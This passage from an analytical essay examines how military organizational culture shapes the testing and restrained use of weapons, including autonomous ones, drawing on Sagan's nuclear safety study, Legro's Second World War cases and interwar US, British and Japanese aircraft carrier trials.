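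Crews on carriers and submarines also have a personal reason for caution, because they may die if they make a mistake. An autonomous weapon's mistakes often harm other people instead. *Toward A Fail-Safe Air Force Culture* (Ericson, 2012) observed that designers tolerate more failures when an aircraft carries no pilot. Remotely piloted aircraft had 10.05 serious accidents per 100,000 flying hours, compared with 2.89 for equivalent crewed aircraft. Part of the difference may come from newer technology, but a service probably cannot rely on self-preservation to make it test drones carefully.

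### Sagan's test of the two theories

The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the safety record of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). The case should have favored the high-reliability view, because leaders gave safety a very high priority, money was plentiful, and crews worked under strict discipline. Finding that dangerous errors were common even under these conditions would therefore be evidence against that view.

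Sagan found many dangerous incidents in formerly classified archives. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder and shot at it. The shooting set off the wrong alarm at an air base in Wisconsin, which sent pilots running to their aircraft for war. An official drove onto the runway to stop them. Days later, radar operators detected a satellite near Cuba just as someone ran a test tape of a missile attack, and they reported the attack as real. On other occasions, Air Force officers tampered with missiles so that they could launch them without orders.

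Sagan's conference paper *Limits of safety* summarizes his argument that backup devices in complex organizations often share hidden weaknesses, that tight coupling spreads failures, and that members protect their own interests, which limits what the organization learns from near-accidents. The last point matters most for testing, because if units report only incidents that don't threaten their interests, testers will underestimate how often a weapon fails.

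Optimists can reply that the defenses worked, since no American nuclear weapon has detonated by accident. Sagan gives more credit to luck and to the good sense of individuals. *A Limit to Safety* (2023), from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, similarly warns against inferring future safety from the absence of nuclear detonations in populated areas since 1945. The near-accidents show that discipline and money were not enough to prevent serious errors, but they cannot fully settle the dispute because neither theory specifies how many would refute it.

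Researchers could test Sagan's argument on AI by comparing a military service's own count of incidents with an autonomous weapon to an outsider's count. If Sagan is right, the service's count should be lower, and the gap should be widest where careers depend on the weapon. Jeffrey Ding, who studied the Patriot and Aegis air defense systems, faults both theories for neglecting how software is developed.

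### Six predictors

*The Culture of Military Organizations* (Mansoor and Murray) quotes the historian Isabel Hull's view that culture is more likely than explicit policy to determine action. Culture and policy can diverge for decades. The US Marine Corps published its doctrine *Warfighting* in 1989, and Marines use its vocabulary, but *Deviance and Innovation* (Drake and McClain, 2024) argues that Marine operations still differ from the doctrine in many ways.

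Identity fit should affect how hard officers look for faults, because they have more reason to find them in a weapon that threatens their role than in one they want. Feelings about status can be strong. RAND's *Considering Military Culture and Values When Adopting AI* (2020) recounts that combat veterans were outraged when the Pentagon announced a medal for drone pilots, and the Pentagon backed down. The indicator is whether the weapon supports or replaces the specialty of most senior officers. A researcher should judge this from the weapon's task, because its sponsors may describe it misleadingly. Drake and McClain cite Terry Pierce's finding that innovators succeed partly by disguising disruptive changes. Sponsors who present a new weapon as a minor upgrade may also avoid the tests it would otherwise face.

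How a military treats people who report errors determines how much its testers learn. Ericson contrasts the carrier deck with Strategic Air Command, which ran the Air Force's nuclear bombers and missiles and had a reputation for dismissing commanders after failed inspections. A former guard told Ericson that his main job had been to pass inspections at all costs, and the guard was still too ashamed to let him publish the details. The US military had 32 accidents involving nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, most of them in the Air Force, but Ericson concedes that without comparison data nobody can say what part the command's culture played. Before an autonomous weapon arrives, researchers can trace the careers of people who reported faults in older equipment. They can also compare the number of near-miss reports with the number of accidents. A unit that has accidents but reports no near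 misses is probably hiding near misses or failing to notice them.

Testers also need rank, career prospects and independence, or they may give in when a program manager objects. NASA's safety offices got most of their money from the activities they oversaw, and safety careers had lost prestige by the time of the *Columbia* accident. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board contrasted this with the Aerospace Corporation, a separate organization that verifies Air Force rockets before launch. About 2.9% of the Air Force program's rockets failed, compared with 14.6% in the commercial sector, although the two groups' rockets and budgets may also have differed. A researcher can check who pays for a service's test office and whether its officers are promoted as often as their peers.

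Services also differ in whether they trust the operator's judgment or the system's. Officers who see operators as the main source of error may treat automation as a safety measure and ask for less proof that it works. Officers who trust operators should demand more evidence before letting a machine act alone. But that trust may also lead a service to skip tests of software that only makes recommendations, on the assumption that a person will catch its mistakes. Automation bias makes this assumption risky. CNA, a research organization that advises the US Navy, warned in 2019 against both trusting AI too much and refusing to use it. Because trust in operators can either increase or reduce testing, it should predict tight operating limits better than the amount of testing. A service's rules for older automated equipment help show which it trusts, especially whether crews may override the equipment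 and what happens to those who do.

A service that regularly runs realistic trials already has the ranges, the trained opponents and the expectation of unpleasant surprises that a good test requires. Carrier crews generally changed a procedure only after a unit had demonstrated and documented an improvement at sea. Naval Reactors also analyzed worst-case failures, which NASA had not adequately prepared for. A service's ordinary exercises indicate whether it has this habit. If the home side almost always wins, or referees restart the exercise when it loses, the service is unlikely to test an autonomous weapon against an opponent who can defeat it.

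A service shows how it ranks speed against assurance when a deadline arrives before testing has produced enough evidence. Before the *Columbia* accident, NASA gave shuttle employees screensavers that counted down to a space station milestone, while its managers maintained that safety came first. Dulac and colleagues report that the shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers at any time, for a little over 4,000 of its most critical components. A researcher can count how often a service postponed delivery and how often it shortened the test when its earlier programs ran late.

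### When a service tests to obstruct

Identity fit is the hardest predictor to use, because a poor fit can lead to more testing for the wrong reason. For example, an air force led by fighter pilots might evaluate a pilotless interceptor that completes 300 trials without misidentifying a target, which shows an error rate below about 1%. The pilots might then demand 3,000 error-free trials to show a rate below 0.1%, yet approve a new missile for their own aircraft after 30 trials. The number of interceptor trials alone would make this air force look more careful than it is.

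The new demand could also reject an interceptor that is much better than the pilots require. If the interceptor's true error rate were 0.02%, a fifth of the rate the pilots would accept, its chance of completing 3,000 independent trials without an error would be 0.9998³⁰⁰⁰, or about 55%, so it would fail the test about 45% of the time. A fair test plan would state how many errors the weapon may make and how likely a good weapon is to fail.

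Resistance to new technology can be prudent. Rochlin and colleagues saw aircraft carrier crews use grease pencils to record data from sophisticated radars. An outsider might see this as a sensible backup in case the computers failed, or as an old habit. They described the difficulty as separating "functional conservatism from pure tradition", and the same difficulty arises when officers ask for one more trial.

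Three signs help distinguish honest from obstructive testing. First, honest testers fix the criteria in advance. They may add a requirement later if a trial reveals an unexpected hazard, but they can point to the result that prompted it. In the example, the interceptor had a clean record, so the tenfold increase needs some other justification.

Another sign is whether the service holds its existing weapon to the same standard. If pilots misidentify 2% of targets, a service that demands an error rate of 0.1% from the interceptor should explain why. It might have a good reason, since pilots make their mistakes separately, whereas every copy of a program can make the same mistake on the same day. The comparison should therefore cover the harm each weapon is likely to do, and estimating that harm may take a different number of trials for each. The service can make this comparison only if it has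 measured its pilots' error rate.

The last sign is whether the service accepts a favorable result. After the weapon passes, an honest service fields it under the conditions the tests covered or pays for the next stage. It may still decline to buy the weapon because of cost, which is more believable if it cited cost as a concern before the trials. Demanding another study without saying what result would be enough suggests obstruction.

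When a weapon fits a service's culture, the service may test it too leniently, which is the opposite error from obstructing a weapon that fits poorly. Both errors have similar signs. A service that wants a weapon may relax the criteria after a failure, avoid comparing the weapon with its predecessor, or explain away an unfavorable result. Lenient testing is probably more dangerous to civilians and friendly troops, because it lets an inadequately tested weapon enter service, while obstruction usually leaves the old weapon in place. Obstruction also harms people if the old weapon is less accurate.

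A tester who wants to block a weapon may still find a real fault that its supporters missed, and engineers should fix it whoever found it. But the tester's motive matters in a study of culture, because a researcher who counts hostile trials as evidence of a careful culture will expect the same care for weapons that the service likes.

### What would count against the predictions

Each prediction below compares services, or weapons within a service, that had similar money, time and levels of threat.

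| Feature of the culture | What to record beforehand | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity fit | Whether the weapon supports or replaces the specialty of most senior officers | Favored and unwelcome weapons face equally strict criteria, and the service accepts results for both |
| Treatment of people who report errors | Their later careers; near-miss reports per accident | Services that punish reporters disclose and repair as many test failures as services that protect them |
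| Rank, careers and independence of testers | Who funds the test office; how often testers win promotion | Dependent, low-ranking testers stop as many faulty weapons as independent ones |
| Trust in the operator or the system | Rules and penalties for overriding older automated equipment | Services that trust operators give machines equal freedom on the same evidence |
| Habit of realistic trials | How often the home side loses exercises | Services with demanding exercises test autonomous weapons under easy conditions |
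| Speed against assurance | Past choices between postponing delivery and shortening tests | Services that used to protect tests shorten them just as often for autonomous weapons |

The evidence is strongest for independent testers and protection for people who report errors, because the contrast between NASA and the Navy's submarine programs is relevant to both. But the comparison cannot show which feature mattered most, because Naval Reactors encouraged dissent, gave its technical staff authority and planned for the worst case, while NASA was weak in all three respects. To separate their effects, researchers would need cases where only some of the features are present, such as a service that has independent testers but a record of punishing people who report faults.

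The features may also affect one another. If independent testers can resist pressure, a service that has them should treat favored and unwelcome weapons more alike than a service that lacks them. Researchers could check this by comparing a favored weapon with an unwelcome one in each service, which would hold that service's leadership and budget roughly constant.

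## Has military culture predicted restraint in the use of weapons?

Jeffrey Legro's research on Britain and Germany in the Second World War is the closest existing test of whether military culture predicts restraint. Between the wars, governments had condemned submarine attacks on merchant and passenger ships, the bombing of civilians, and poison gas as barbaric. Britain and Germany both entered the war wanting limits on all three. A German submarine broke the limit on attacking ships the day Britain declared war. The limit on bombing lasted about nine months, and the limit on gas held until the end of the war, despite several accidents. In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, Legro (1994) asked why some accidents led to escalation while others did not.

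The strength of the law does not explain the order in which the limits failed. The limit on submarine warfare failed first, although it had some of the most detailed law behind it. The submarine rules, which the major powers accepted in 1930 and reaffirmed in 1936, prohibited a submarine from sinking a merchant or passenger ship without first providing for the safety of the people on board. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the first use of gas. No treaty covered bombing, and the two countries reached an understanding about it only when the war began.

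### Four explanations

One explanation is friction, the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's term for the many small things that go wrong in war. Frightened, tired people act on poor information, so accidents happen more or less at random. Accidents should be most common where operations are complex and fighting is intense.

The security dilemma, in which one side's precautions make the other feel less safe, can also affect whether limits on weapons hold. A limit is fragile if whoever breaks it first gains a large advantage, because each side is then afraid to wait. If striking first gains little, both sides can take the time to find out whether an apparent violation was an accident.

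Standard organization theory, which Posen's work draws on, predicts that armed forces with similar structures will behave alike. In this theory, they want freedom from civilian interference, prefer to attack, and follow their routines. It should therefore be hard to stop a service from using a weapon for which it already has crews and plans.

Legro's own explanation is a service's organizational culture, specifically its beliefs about the right way to fight. He expects a service to break limits on the means of war it favors and to keep limits on those it dislikes.

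| Explanation | Submarines | Bombing | Gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction | Violations equally likely in both navies | Both countries escalate | Both escalate |
| Security dilemma | Both hold back, because waiting costs little | Both hold back | Both escalate, because surprise pays |
| Standard organization theory | Both escalate | Both escalate | Both escalate |
| Organizational culture | Germany escalates, Britain holds back | Britain escalates, Germany holds back | Both hold back |
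| What happened | Germany broke the limit first | Britain broke the limit first | Neither used gas against the other |

### The sinking of the *Athenia*

Hitler had a strong reason to restrain Germany's U-boats. Their unrestricted attacks in the First World War had helped bring the United States into the war, and in 1939 he hoped to avoid fighting Britain or America. U-boat captains put to sea in August with orders to obey the submarine rules. Their commander, Karl Dönitz, reminded them of those orders on September 3, the day Britain declared war.

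By then 18 of Germany's 26 ocean-going U-boats had taken up positions around the British Isles. One of them, U-30, was about 250 miles northwest of Ireland under a young captain named Lemp. That evening he sighted a ship and decided it was an enemy warship. The ship was actually the British liner *Athenia*, whose crew knew about the war but trusted the submarine rules to protect them. U-30 came within about 800 yards and fired two torpedoes. The sinking killed 112 people, and 1,088 escaped in lifeboats.

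Lemp said he had taken the *Athenia* for an auxiliary cruiser, an armed merchant ship, because it was zigzagging without lights. According to Legro, it was doing neither. The evening was clear, and at such short range Lemp could hardly have missed the outline of the lifeboats or the lack of guns. There is also no evidence that he thought the liner had detected him. He could have waited and looked again at little risk.

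Legro attributes the mistake to training. Dönitz had revived the First World War doctrine of attacking trade, and he taught his captains to be aggressive and not to miss opportunities. Their training covered so little about telling lawful targets from unlawful ones that the navy had to explain the procedure on the eve of war. When news of the sinking reached Berlin, Hitler and the head of the navy, Erich Raeder, were convinced that no U-boat could have done it, given the orders, but Dönitz, who had trained the captains, thought one of them very well might have.

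Britain called the attack intentional and took defensive measures, some of which violated the spirit of the submarine rules. German submariners then cited those measures when asking for permission to attack merchant ships freely. By October, Germany was attacking British merchant ships largely without restriction.

Naval staff also discussed how to hide violations. On September 22 a staff officer proposed giving "silent approval" for attacks on darkened ships in areas where only British vessels sailed. Captains would have to write in their war diaries that they had mistaken any merchant ship they sank for a warship, which was also Lemp's explanation. Dönitz testified after the war that the navy never issued such an order, but the historian Peter Padfield describes the practice as official policy. The proposal alone makes the diaries poor evidence of how often captains made honest mistakes.

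### The submarine that held its fire

The Royal Navy believed that battleships decided wars at sea, and it looked down on submarines as a weapon for weaker powers. It used its own submarines mainly to gather intelligence and occasionally to attack warships, and did not train their crews to attack merchant ships. Consistent with this, its first submarine accident of the war came on September 10, 1939, when *Triton* torpedoed another British submarine, *Oxley*, by mistake.

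On December 12 the British submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* 2,000 yards away. Its captain surfaced and ordered the liner to stop for a search, as the rules required, but a German aircraft chased the submarine off. The *Bremen* was serving as a troopship, so the captain could lawfully have torpedoed it without surfacing. He reported that he considered himself bound by international law, which his superiors had stressed when the war began.

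Dönitz had stressed the same rules to his captains, so orders alone cannot explain the difference. But the two captains' circumstances also differed. Lemp met the *Athenia* on the first day of Britain's war, while *Salmon*'s captain had had three months to adjust and had probably heard about the outcry over the *Athenia*. One captain's conduct is also weak evidence about a whole navy. And by the spring of 1940 Britain was attacking German merchant ships without restriction too, so its naval culture may have delayed escalation but did not prevent it.

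### Bombing and gas

Britain escalated the air war. The Royal Air Force (RAF) had believed since the First World War that bombing an enemy's homeland could win a war, largely by breaking civilian morale. Germany's air force existed mainly to defeat enemy aircraft and support the army. On the night of May 11, 1940, British bombers attacked the German city of Mönchengladbach, possibly by accident, and four days later the British government approved a bombing offensive. Germany did not retaliate. Hitler reportedly assumed that someone had panicked or that the RAF had acted on its own.

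On August 24, twelve German bombers overshot factories and oil refineries about twenty miles east of London and hit the city, killing four people. The raid's small scale suggested a mistake. Prime Minister Winston Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and about a hundred British bombers set out for Berlin. In July he had already asked about bombing Berlin, with September 1 as a planning date. Legro argues that the RAF shaped this choice. Churchill had earlier doubted that bombing civilians could win a war, but air force officers had been lobbying him for months, and bombing was the attack on Germany that Britain was best prepared to make.

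Neither the British nor the German army liked gas. British officers resented the civilian chemists who came with it, and many looked down on technical weapons in general. German doctrine relied on fast movement, which gas slowed down. Both countries therefore overlooked incidents that could have given them a reason to start using it. When Polish defenders killed several German soldiers with mustard gas in September 1939, the German military assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered it, and General Halder stopped the foreign ministry from using the incident as propaganda. In 1941 German commanders received five reports of Soviet gas attacks, and twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds. The commanders decided there was too little "objective" evidence, though they conceded that a single gas bomb might have fallen.

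The Allies did the same in December 1943, when German aircraft hit an American ship at Bari in Italy that was secretly carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. Gas spread through the harbor and over the town. By Legro's account about 1,000 civilians died, as well as soldiers, many of them from contaminated water and air. The Allies censored the medical reports, and when they could no longer keep the accident secret they prepared a statement that their policy was not to use gas first. The number of deaths evidently did not determine how governments responded, since the London raid had killed four people and led to an attack on Berlin within days.

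### How a service's preferences affect limits

Military culture affects a limit on a weapon's use well before anyone violates it. A service gives its favored weapon the money, the best officers and the detailed plans. Crews practice attacking with it but get little practice in restraint, which becomes urgent only when political leaders impose a limit. Crews then receive that limit as a written order that conflicts with most of what they have learned.

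After an incident, the same service gives political leaders the facts and the options. Those leaders rarely have another source of expertise during a war, and they can choose only among the plans that exist. RAF intelligence reported that bombing was having large effects on German morale, but Legro thinks this conclusion owed more to wishful thinking than to evidence. A service that dislikes a weapon tends to doubt reports that the enemy has used it and to present incidents as accidents.

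Punishment also differed. Hitler was furious about the raid on London and sent the bomber crews to the infantry, but Lemp received only a minimal rebuke. Other U-boat captains could conclude that violating the rules carried little risk.

### How strong is the evidence?

Legro's summary covers seven outcomes, counting the *Oxley* and the *Bremen* separately. Culture correctly predicts all seven, and standard organization theory correctly predicts three. Friction and the security dilemma each correctly predict two of the six outcomes for which he records a definite prediction.

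The score is less impressive than it looks. Excluding the *Oxley*, which broke no limit, there are six outcomes, two of them escalations. Someone who knew there were two escalations but had to guess which they were would have a one in fifteen chance of choosing the right pair. Even that calculation treats the cases as independent, although they involve the same two governments in the same war.

Legro also coded both the cultures and the outcomes himself, knowing what had happened, so his results depend on his judgment, which is sometimes debatable. The historian Williamson Murray thinks the Luftwaffe did emphasize strategic bombing, and if he is right, culture wrongly predicts German escalation in May 1940. Legro attributes the RAF's restraint with gas to its preference for explosives and incendiaries, but he acknowledges that gas suited the RAF's way of fighting better than the army's, so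 culture could also have explained the RAF using gas. He also treats friction inconsistently. In the text, it makes an incident equally likely in both navies, but in the summary it predicts none for either the *Athenia* or the *Bremen*. Correcting this would not change friction's score.

Desch questioned whether such cases can test cultural theories. He argued in *Culture Clash* that these theories may usefully supplement realism, which explains what states do mainly by power and material interests, but he faulted their supporters for choosing cases that cannot show which theory is better. In a published exchange, *Isms and Schisms* (Duffield, Farrell and colleagues, 1999), John Duffield agreed that this was true of some cases, but replied that cases in which both theories predict the same outcome can still show, as a first step, that a cultural explanation is plausible. Legro (1996), in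 *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step*, had described war as a "least likely" setting for culture to matter, since most people expect material concerns to dominate when survival is at stake.

The bombing case is a better reply to Desch than the gas case. The two air forces fought in the same war, under the same understanding, but responded differently to similar incidents. In the gas case, both countries held back, which several theories predict.

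### Fear of retaliation and moral taboos

In 1994 Legro compared four explanations, but did not include fear of retaliation, the obvious rival explanation for restraint in using gas. The security dilemma concerns fear that makes a side strike first, but fear can also preserve a limit if each side expects to suffer at least as much from the reply as it gains from the attack. Legro's own documents show that in 1942 the British army wanted to ignore Japan's use of gas in China because it worried about gas attacks on India. Legro points out that the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept evidence that Japan had used gas in 1944, when India was no longer at risk. This suggests that fear of retaliation was not their only reason, but it doesn't show how much that fear had mattered earlier.

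Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, agree that fear of retaliation does not fully explain why armies refrained from using gas. They ask why governments dreaded retaliation with gas more than retaliation with incendiary bombs, since the threat of being firebombed did not stop them from burning cities. They also list wars in which armies did not use gas even though their opponents could not have replied in kind, including the Korean War and the French war in Algeria. The United States did not use gas against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels in the Pacific, where it would have been very effective.

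Historians generally agree that armies were poorly prepared for gas warfare in 1939. Price and Tannenwald attribute this largely to a taboo, a shared moral rule against using a weapon whatever its military value. They argue that decades of moral and legal condemnation kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. Legro instead attributes the lack of preparation to the armies' own habits and preferences. Both explanations may be right, because officers also grew up in societies that condemned gas.

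A weapon that the military is ready to use but the public condemns can help separate the two explanations. American forces were fully prepared to use nuclear weapons in the years after 1945, and for about a decade the United States had little reason to fear nuclear retaliation. It still did not use them in Korea or in the crises over Berlin and Taiwan's offshore islands. Tannenwald concludes that a nuclear taboo both strengthened deterrence and produced restraint where deterrence did not operate. This restraint is hard to explain with a theory based on what the services prefer. However, presidents reserved the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves and later added locks that prevent unauthorized use, so the services had less influence than the RAF had in 1940. Price and Tannenwald also accept that chance, a shortage of bombs and the opinions of allies may have contributed.

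In *Cooperation under Fire*, Legro (1995) extended the research to American and Soviet documents and compared culture with the balance of power and international norms as explanations of restraint. In *Which norms matter?*, Legro (1997) rated the rules on each means of war by how specific they were, how long they had lasted and how widely states accepted them. These ratings did not match the outcomes well, mainly because the submarine rules were strong but failed almost immediately. The services' cultures matched the outcomes better. The comparison counts against the idea that a clear and widely accepted rule is enough to produce restraint, but not against a taboo on gas in particular, since moral disgust may not depend on how well a treaty is drafted.

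Taboos can also weaken. General George Marshall, the head of the US Army, proposed using chemical weapons against the Japanese in 1945. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, uses the proposal to argue that a weapons taboo restrains individuals much less when it conflicts with another strong norm. For example, a commander who believes he must save his own soldiers may see using a forbidden weapon as the lesser wrong.

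### Applying the findings to machines

The U-boat case suggests that operating limits introduced late may not work. If a drone unit trains for months to find and strike targets quickly, a memo about sparing civilian vehicles will probably have little effect unless crews also practice breaking off attacks.

An autonomous weapon has no captain eager for a first success, and engineers can write some limits directly into its software. But somebody has to decide how sure the software must be before it attacks. Suppose that it estimates a probability p that a ship is a warship. Let W be the harm from sinking a liner and M the harm from letting a warship go. Attacking does less expected harm than waiting when (1 − p)W is smaller than pM, which means when

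p > W / (W + M)

A service that considers a wrongful sinking nine times as bad as a missed target should require 90% certainty that a target is legitimate before attacking. A service that considers the two errors equally bad would set the threshold at 50% and attack many more doubtful targets. Officials would choose this threshold months in advance, replacing the kind of judgment the captain made in the *Athenia* case, and a service that is reluctant to miss opportunities may choose a low one. Investigators could at least read the threshold afterward, whereas they had only Lemp's word for what he had been thinking.

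Legro's findings about accidents also suggest that after an autonomous weapon hits the wrong target, a service that favors the weapon would blame the enemy, the weather or the operator and keep using it. A service that dislikes the weapon would probably ground it after a similar error.

The gas case is less useful because any use of gas clearly broke the limit, and the two sides had warned each other that they would answer in kind. Even so, violations were hard to confirm. In 1942 Britain had no means of checking whether Soviet claims of German gas attacks were true. Limits on autonomous weapons are often matters of degree, such as how large an area a drone may search, so outsiders may find it even harder to tell whether a service is keeping them, which an enemy would need to know before it could reward restraint.

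Restraint in using a weapon also does not imply a demand for proof that it works. In December 1939 British tests of gas sprayed from the air led officials to call it "a potential weapon of great value", but the services held back because of what they already believed. The Royal Navy's low opinion of submarines, which helps explain why *Salmon* held its fire, also made the navy careless about testing. It relied on a sonar device called ASDIC to protect its battleships from U-boats, but never tested the device critically enough to appreciate its flaws.

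## How did navies test the aircraft carrier between the world wars?

The interwar aircraft carrier offers a fairer comparison of how services test a new weapon than Legro's wartime cases, because three navies developed it at the same time, in peacetime, starting from the same British experience. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships but let the American and Japanese navies each convert two unfinished battle cruisers into very large carriers. When it was signed, neither navy had flown an aircraft from a carrier of its own, and both had almost twenty years to learn how before they fought each other.

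### The trials against the *Ostfriesland*

In the United States, the argument about aircraft at sea began with a bombing test whose rules the Army and Navy could not agree on. Brigadier General William Mitchell of the Army's air service told the public that aircraft could sink battleships. He wanted a separate air force to control all military aviation. The Navy opposed him, mainly because it wanted to keep its own aircraft. It had acquired several German warships that it had to destroy by August 1921, including the battleship *Ostfriesland*, and invited the Army to help bomb them off Virginia.

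The Navy planned to start with small bombs, move up to larger ones, and send inspectors aboard between attacks. Mitchell wanted to use bombs of any size, in any number, until the ship sank. The minutes of two planning conferences, in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Naval Bombing Experiments*, record the disagreement. Mitchell asked for a site 30 miles off Cape Hatteras, but the Navy chose one about twice as far from shore. He complained that his aircraft could not keep circling while inspectors worked. When he said his crews would want to follow up their attacks, a Navy captain replied that "we want to determine the effect".

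Each side's rules favored the result it wanted. Mitchell's heavy bombs and site close to shore made a quick sinking likely, while the Navy's more distant site and inspections made it slower and harder. The Navy also had technical reasons for its rules. Johnson, the officer who commanded the aircraft, explains in *The Naval Bombing Experiments Off the Virginia Capes* that the water at Mitchell's site was too deep to anchor the targets. Johnson was openly defending the Navy, but Mitchell was just as partisan.

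Over two days in July, aircraft dropped 57 bombs of up to about 1,000 pounds on the anchored *Ostfriesland* and scored 16 direct hits. Johnson (1921) reported soon afterward in *The Naval Bombing Experiments* that none penetrated the armored decks. Bombs that exploded in the water beside the ship did more damage, and by noon on the second day its stern had sunk five feet. Bombers then dropped seven 2,000-pound bombs. All missed, but three exploded close enough to damage the hull badly, and the ship sank 22 minutes after the first of the seven fell.

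After Mitchell's crews sank their target, his opponents quickly pointed out the test's limits. According to the Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2021), General John Pershing hoped that nobody would treat tests on obsolete battleships as conclusive. A joint Army and Navy board noted that the targets could not maneuver, shoot back or repair damage. Mitchell answered that his own crews had worked under the heaviest restrictions.

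A less famous trial was closer to combat. Thirteen Navy seaplanes had to find the old battleship *Iowa*, which was moving under radio control off the coast, and attack it with dummy bombs from 4,000 feet. Two of the 80 bombs hit (2.5%), compared with 28% of the first 57 aimed at the *Ostfriesland* from about half that height. Mitchell's crews did not take part, partly because he saw no point in attacking without live bombs.

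Judged by the signs of obstructive testing, the Navy's tests were mostly not obstructive. The Navy had settled the plan in December 1920, the Army accepted it with one change, and the official observers concluded that the airplane was "a powerful weapon of offense". The Navy later spent heavily on aviation. Still, it had good reason to prefer a slow, technical experiment to a public sinking, and the plan alone cannot show which motive came first.

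### Games, fleet exercises and deck trials

Over the next decade the US Navy tested carriers in three settings. Officers at the Naval War College in Newport, Rhode Island, played war games with detailed rules for movement and damage. Once a year the fleet fought a mock battle at sea, called a Fleet Problem. Crews on USS *Langley*, an experimental ship and the Navy's first carrier, tried out ways of launching and landing aircraft.

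War games at the U.S. Naval War College were cheap and could include ships that did not exist yet. *Winning a Future War* (Friedman, 2018) argues that they let the Navy test strategies and types of warship in ways that full-scale exercises could not. *Military Innovation and Carrier Aviation* (van Tol, 1997) reports that the games suggested a carrier strikes in pulses, because its aircraft attack together and then must return and rearm. The side that strikes first, with the most aircraft, therefore has a large advantage. Admiral William Sims, the college's president, wanted the rules to reflect real data, and the Navy's new Bureau of Aeronautics supplied it. By 1923 the games were influencing the design of both exercises and warships, and the college was using lessons from the exercises to revise the game rules.

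As head of the college's tactics department, Captain Joseph Reeves had learned from the games that the number of aircraft in the air was the best measure of a carrier's striking power. In October 1925 he took command of the battle fleet's aircraft and discovered that *Langley* had never had more than six in the air at once. In his first lecture he told his pilots that they had "no conception of the capabilities and limitations of the air force", as the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2025) recounts.

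The number was low largely because the Americans had copied a British procedure. After each landing, the crew moved the aircraft to an elevator and lowered it into the hangar before the next one could land. Reeves's crews began parking aircraft on the deck instead, behind a barrier that stopped landing aircraft from hitting them. They also divided the deck work among specialized teams in colored jerseys. Wildenberg (2005) reports in *Midway* that *Langley* could keep 16 aircraft in the air by February 1926 and 22 a year later, that it sailed with 42 on board in April 1928, and that the much larger *Saratoga* launched 83 in a mock raid on the Panama Canal in January 1929.

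A rough calculation shows why these numbers mattered. In prewar practice, American bombs hit a maneuvering ship about 20% of the time. If each bomber has an independent 20% chance of a hit, the chance that n bombers all miss is

0.8ⁿ

Six bombers would all miss about 26% of the time, but 22 would all miss less than 1% of the time. These figures treat every aircraft aloft as a bomber, though some would be fighters. A game that gave each carrier six aircraft would make the carrier seem a minor threat, while one based on *Langley*'s later figures would make it a threat to any ship in range. Reeves's trials therefore changed the results that the next game could produce.

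The trials also affected shipbuilding. MacDonald's *Flattops in the War Games* records that *Langley* first joined a Fleet Problem in March 1925. According to the U.S. Navy, trials in which escorts sailed in a circle around *Langley* went so well that Admiral Robison urged faster completion of *Saratoga* and its sister ship *Lexington*. Those two ships fought each other in later exercises, and time after time the one that struck first won. The Navy responded by developing an aircraft that could search for enemy carriers and dive-bomb them.

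The program missed some problems. In the exercises the carriers fought at short range, so aircraft could circle until the whole group had taken off. At the Battle of Midway in June 1942 the target was much farther away, the squadrons arrived separately, and the Japanese nearly destroyed the torpedo squadrons. The Navy also knew so little about Japanese naval aircraft that in its games it usually gave them the same characteristics as American ones. Van Tol is puzzled that the college did so little work in the 1930s on fighting with several carriers at once, even though Reeves commanded the whole fleet by then.

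### How Moffett secured flying careers

Rear Admiral William Moffett led the Bureau of Aeronautics from its creation in 1921 until his death in 1933. In the mid-1920s Congress required the commanders of carriers, seaplane tenders and naval air stations to be aviators. This gave pilots the kind of route to senior rank that Rosen's theory requires. A shorter course for aviation observers let established officers like Reeves qualify without becoming pilots. As a result, the Navy had people who understood aircraft and were senior enough to test them on a large scale.

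Moffett protected Reeves from interference and accepted a high rate of damage to aircraft in training, so a crash did not end an experiment. He also promoted naval aviation by courting Congress and backing a popular film about naval fliers. His bureau therefore both supplied the data and was the main advocate for the weapon being tested. The General Board, a panel of senior officers that advised on which ships to build, acted as a check on the bureau. Few of its members were aviators. In the early 1920s the board warned against relying on "mere theories as to the future development of new and untried weapons". It asked for evidence, and when the exercises produced some, it supported carriers while continuing to support battleships.

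### Divided control in Britain

The Royal Navy ran extensive flight tests on the carrier *Eagle* in 1920, when the Americans had no carrier. *Eagle* could keep six aircraft in the air, the same number that Reeves found on *Langley* five years later. Britain reached this limit first but took much longer than the United States to get past it, a delay that needs explaining.

Van Tol mostly blames divided control. In 1918 the government merged naval and army aviation into the Royal Air Force (RAF), which took the navy's experienced fliers. Promotion in the RAF depended on a belief in strategic bombing, so flying from ships was a poor career choice. The navy had to request aircraft from an Air Ministry that was often hostile. An experiment like Reeves's needed more aircraft per ship, and the RAF opposed larger air groups because each naval aircraft left less money for bombers. No senior officer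 in the navy had both the knowledge and the authority to do what Reeves did.

British admirals wanted aircraft chiefly to find the enemy fleet and correct the aim of battleships' guns. They were so sure of this role that they had little reason to explore others. The Royal Navy also had no equivalent of the U.S. Naval War College at Newport where its officers could have examined other uses on paper, even without aircraft.

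Money, rather than naval culture, may explain Britain's prewar delay. Britain could not afford to replace its early carriers, whose size and layout restricted any trial on board, and van Tol concludes that it was "learning the wrong lessons from the wrong ships". A more curious navy might have faced the same limits. The British learned quickly once war came, and by the winter of 1940 their carriers in the Mediterranean were using radar to direct fighters against Italian bombers. The US Navy adopted the method after confirming it in exercises in 1941. The British government's decision about who owned the aircraft probably contributed at least as much to the prewar delay as naval beliefs did.

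### Japan's carriers and the Midway war game

In April 1941 Japan grouped its carriers into the First Air Fleet, the most powerful naval air force in the world. The fleet trained hard and accepted many casualties to find out what worked. The navy had earlier lost time by building its first two large carriers with several stacked flight decks, probably on British advice. The arrangement worked so badly that the navy rebuilt both ships in the mid-1930s.

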